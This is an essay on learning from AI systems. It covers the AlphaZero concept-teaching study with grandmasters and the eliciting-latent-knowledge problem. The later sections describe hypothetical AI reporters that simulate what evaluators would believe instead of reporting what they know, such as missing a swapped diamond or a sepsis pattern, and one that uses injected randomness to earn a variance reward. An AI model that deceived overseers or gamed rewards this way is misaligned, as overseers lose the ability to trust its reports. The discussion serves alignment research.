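The method produces many directions that are useless or already familiar. To favour advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo chess rating scale.

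They then tested whether each concept could be taught to another AI system. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the full version in fewer than 20 percent of the positions that illustrated the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. They compared the result with that of training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, because training on any positions from a stronger player's games might help a little. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates.

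The last filter was for novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's own games and grandmasters' games through the network and found the main directions in each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept from the same number of directions in each set, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games gave the closer match for every number they tried. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the test for teachability and 17 or 18 would pass both.

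Both filters are imperfect. The student was a younger AlphaZero, with the same design and much of the same training, so it might easily learn ideas that a person couldn't. The novelty score compares games rather than players' knowledge, and a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely comes up in their games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty is partly subjective, since any complex idea in chess will resemble some known ones.

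### Teaching four grandmasters

Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts, with a different set for each player. They first tried four puzzles per concept without help. They then saw the same puzzles with the lines of play that AlphaZero had calculated, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description of any concept. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move.

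| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four grandmasters improved, and together they went from solving 25 percent of the puzzles to solving 47 percent. For the fourth, the paper reports a gain of 6 percentage points, but going from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15 is a gain of 9. An earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), gives 38 and 44 percent, which would fit a second score of 7 of 16. Either way, this player solved only one more puzzle than before.

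In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further, to attack a knight's square on the kingside, and brought it back to the grandmaster's square after Black advanced a pawn to chase it away. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king, so the detour helps White even though it looks like a waste of time. White can then give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and come out ahead, whereas White would be losing without the pawn's advance. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

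Good players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing pieces, so only the combination was new. Schut and colleagues tried to describe the concept in words but warn that they may not have captured it, and concede that it isn't obvious what its puzzles have in common. The grandmasters may therefore have learned it as tacit knowledge, from examples alone.

### What the chess study can't rule out

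Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero, but that error seems too small. If 8 concepts gained whole puzzles, 2 lost some and the net gain was 11, the standard error must be at least 0.32, so the average gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. That would still be unlikely to occur by chance, but it is much weaker evidence than the published figure implies.

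The larger problem is that the study had no control group. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster might simply have started looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but consider it less likely because players at this level already look for moves that aren't obvious. Still, the grandmasters missed three-quarters of AlphaZero's moves at first, so a hint about what kind of move to look for could well have helped.

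A control group could have studied solutions for one concept and taken the final test on another. The researchers ran a similar comparison with the AI student, which learned a concept faster from that concept's own positions than from random ones. But top grandmasters have little time, and the researchers chose to use it to cover more concepts instead of adding a control group. They call the result a proof of concept, which is fair. It shows that champions can choose more of AlphaZero's moves after studying its play, but not that they acquired the concepts the researchers had extracted.

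The scoring also uses the model as the reference and marks the experts on their agreement with it, the reverse of the usual roles. AlphaZero's record makes this reasonable in chess, but a hospital would need outcomes showing that its model was right before it could mark physicians this way.

### Learning from what a model explains

Most people who learn from AI systems learn from written explanations, not from puzzles. *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) measured how much people learn from such explanations in a study with 118 participants. Each participant worked with a language model to find a strategy for solving a problem, then had to carry out the solution alone. The separation matters because someone who can keep consulting the model might succeed by copying its answers.

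Participants generally did better with models that had higher benchmark scores, but the relationship was inconsistent, with some models far from the trend. Shi and colleagues conclude that passing on knowledge is a separate ability that developers need to train for. A hospital that wanted a model to teach junior physicians therefore couldn't just pick the one with the best exam results. Participants carried out a plan they had just discussed, which is an easier test than the grandmasters' unseen puzzles, so good results would not show that people could apply the idea elsewhere.

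A strong model might teach badly for at least two reasons. Its explanation may be unfaithful, so the learner studies the wrong thing. It may also organise the subject too differently from the learner. In the experiment with machine teachers described earlier, people generally learned more from teachers whose similarity judgments were close to their own. If this also holds for experts, a model may have the most difficulty teaching them the knowledge they would find most valuable.

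Teaching is easier when someone has written the knowledge down. The system in *Fix the Mind, Not the Move* uses an expert's knowledge, which researchers coded as separate rules and facts. In a study with 20 users, it corrected 90 percent of their misconceptions. But it treats every difference from the expert as a gap in the learner's knowledge, and nobody has a similar list of what AlphaZero knows.

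### The diamond in the vault

In chess, the grandmasters could study AlphaZero's moves and see how they turned out. But people often can't check a model's conclusions and have to rely on its reports. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the problem of training a model to report what it knows about things that people can't observe.

In one example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault by controlling the vault's many sensors and moving parts, in combinations too complicated for the owner to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, takes what a camera shows and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such videos.

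The diamond could look safe on video because a series of actions kept it safe, or because the actions swapped it for a fake or tampered with the camera. To predict the video correctly when there is a swap or tampering, the predictor must somehow represent what happened. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge because the predictor has the information but the video doesn't show it.

The obvious solution is to add a "reporter", a part of the model that answers questions using the predictor's internal state. People can train it on simple cases in which they are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers correctly in harder ones. But two very different reporters would do perfectly in training. The direct translator puts the predictor's knowledge into human terms, while the human simulator gives the answer a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. Their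 answers to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" can differ only in the harder cases, where a person might be wrong about what happened.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | A diamond | No | Yes |

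The third case can't be part of the training data, because the people labelling it would answer "yes" themselves. If they included it, the human simulator would score higher.

Suppose a model detects sepsis from a pattern in blood results that no physician recognises, and developers train it to give diagnoses and explanations that physicians approve of. The training could produce a direct translator, which reports what the model knows, or a human simulator, which reports what physicians would conclude. On familiar cases, both would give the diagnosis physicians expect. On a patient who shows only the unfamiliar pattern, the direct translator would report sepsis and the simulator would not. Any measure of agreement with physicians would rate the simulator higher, even though its answer is wrong and the model has the information to do better.

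### Better training data and better simulators

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to favour the direct translator, and for each they look for a bad reporter that would still get a perfect score. They count a method as failing if they can describe one plausible situation in which it produces a bad reporter, because they want a method that keeps working however capable models become.

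One idea is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool observers, and label the cases. The operator might think of software faults 7, 9 and 42 in the camera and exploit number 9. An observer who thought only of faults 12, 17 and 90 would miss it, so a reporter that simulated the observer would get the answer wrong. But a reporter could simulate an observer who checks all 100 faults that a person could think of. This reporter would do perfectly in training and still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

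People could therefore use AI assistants to learn more physics before labelling the cases. The reporter might then simulate these better-informed people. This would be harmless if they knew everything the predictor knew, but they might not. Training gave the predictor its knowledge by adjusting millions of numbers until the predictions were good. Turning that knowledge into science people can follow might take far more computing power than the training did.

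Another proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator answers "yes" whenever the video looks fine. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe how a bad reporter could still earn the reward. Suppose a person watching the video would be 98 percent sure that the diamond was there. The reporter could use details of the predictor's state as a source of randomness and answer "no" in 2 percent of such cases. This variation would have nothing to do with whether the diamond was there.

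These are arguments about what could happen, and Christiano and colleagues say they don't know which reporter would result from training. Their standard is also very strict, so a method that failed only in contrived cases might still be good enough for a hospital, especially if physicians could check some of the answers later.

### An impossibility theorem and its assumptions

Friedl and colleagues state part of the argument mathematically. They define an answer as truthful if it is correct, and as honest if it is the most probable answer according to the model, so an honest model can be wrong. They call a model an "evaluation simulator" if it gives whatever answer its evaluators would believe. The name doesn't mention humans because the evaluators might not be human.

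One theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes in training. If a model can learn the pattern of the mistakes, it can get the best marks in all circumstances only by reproducing them, so every model that gets those marks is an evaluation simulator. For example, if the panel of physicians usually misses sepsis in patients without a fever, a model trained on the panel's labels scores best in training by missing sepsis in those patients too.

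The other theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an engineer who correctly labels ordinary computer programs as working or faulty but would overlook a carefully hidden fault. A model could learn to detect faults or to predict the engineer's verdict, and would perform equally well in training either way. A training method that chooses between models only by performance may therefore produce either one, so it can't guarantee an honest model.

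This second theorem is less surprising than the word "impossibility" suggests. It assumes that the training method doesn't favour either of two models that perform equally well, and it follows almost at once that the method may pick the wrong one. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is. Real training methods do favour some solutions, such as those that are simpler to learn, and this might lead them to either the honest model or the simulator. The theorem also doesn't apply to methods that examine a model's internal states as well as its answers.

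Herrmann and Levinstein worry that a probe of a model's internal states may detect what experts accept rather than what is true, which is the same difference as between the simulator and the translator. Methods that don't use human labels avoid imitating those labels. A post on the forum LessWrong, *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, links the chess study to this approach and cites the researcher Collin Burns's argument that such methods should still work on systems that surpass people. But these methods can leave their results unexplained, since the researchers in the chess study found useful directions but couldn't say exactly what those directions meant.

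### When the concepts don't match

Even a reporter that tried to translate the predictor's knowledge would need human concepts to translate it into. Christiano and colleagues picture both the person and the predictor as using a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The person's diagram might have a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. Translation is simple in this case, because the reporter only has to find the points that contain the diamond and check whether they are inside the vault.

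The predictor's diagram might also have no variables that obviously correspond to diamonds or robbers. Finding the correspondence is the problem of ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of categories someone uses to divide up the world. Christiano and colleagues compare it to receiving the complete code for a simulation of our universe. The code would predict everything, including people walking and talking, but someone would still have to work out which parts of the computation were the people. The researchers think the right answer might be easy to recognise once found, but they have no general procedure for recognising it.

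Friedl and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the model and its developers use the same variables. Without that assumption, it isn't clear what would count as an honest answer to a question about something that has no counterpart in the model. The argument that people and AI systems must share concepts before they can share values depends on the same issue. How serious the issue is depends on whether capable learners end up with similar concepts.

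### The case that learners converge

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that different learners should find the same useful summaries of the world, which he calls natural abstractions. For example, to predict how a gas will push on a piston, one needs its temperature and pressure but not the position of every molecule, because the details average out. If most of the world is like this, any person or network with limited memory should find the same summaries. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea about AI models, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argued that as models become more capable, they represent things in increasingly similar ways, even when some learn from images and others from text, because all their data come from the same world.

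AlphaZero provides some of the better evidence for this view because it learned without human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's internal states. Many of these concepts became predictable around the point in training when the program's knowledge of openings developed rapidly. A second method, which didn't start from a list of human concepts, also found several patterns that people could interpret.

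The comparison of games for the novelty filter suggests the same conclusion, though less directly. Schut and colleagues counted the independent directions each set of games used in the network. In the two layers they went on to study, AlphaZero's games used only 5 and 3 percent more directions than the grandmasters' games. But the counts don't show that the directions were the same, and a few extra ones could still matter a great deal.

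Chess is also an easy case for convergence. The rules define the kings, pawns and squares, so AlphaZero never had to learn what the basic objects were. And even if a concept can be predicted from the network's internal states, the network may not use that concept to choose moves.

### The case that they need not

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network, which plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 percent accuracy in deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play. Guessing would be 50 percent accurate if half of the test positions showed each concept. Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper representations as alien.

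Someone who believes in convergence could reply that the deeper layers have to produce a move and can drop information that no longer affects it. Likewise, a physician who has chosen an antibiotic may stop thinking about the fever pattern that led to the choice. Lower accuracy would then show that a human concept is harder to read from those layers, not that an alien concept has replaced it. The grandmasters missed most of AlphaZero's ideas at first but seem to have learned some of them from a few examples, which fits both views.

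Outside chess, it is hard to tell whether models come to resemble people because they learn about the same world or because people supplied their data. The image models that Takahashi and colleagues compared are a useful test. Those trained on images alone shared only some broad categories with people, while those trained with human labels or captions matched people in more detail. This suggests that learning from the world produces rough agreement, and that the finer agreement comes largely from human language.

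Models can also converge on something other than expert knowledge. The models Hardy and Kim tested on maths lessons agreed with one another far more than with the specialists. Dhimoila and colleagues' 2026 work on sparse autoencoders showed that good translation between two models' internal states doesn't guarantee that their individual concepts match. Much of the evidence for convergence measures overall similarity, but a reporter needs to find particular concepts, such as "the diamond is in the vault".

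The two views are compatible if they apply to different concepts. Everyday objects seem likely to have a counterpart in any model that predicts the world well, and Christiano and colleagues deliberately limit themselves to plain questions about them. Specialised concepts like "high-risk" are less likely to have one, because they depend partly on human purposes. Convergence would solve only part of the problem. In the diamond example, the predictor might represent the diamond exactly as its owner does, and training could still produce a reporter whose answers match what the owner would believe.
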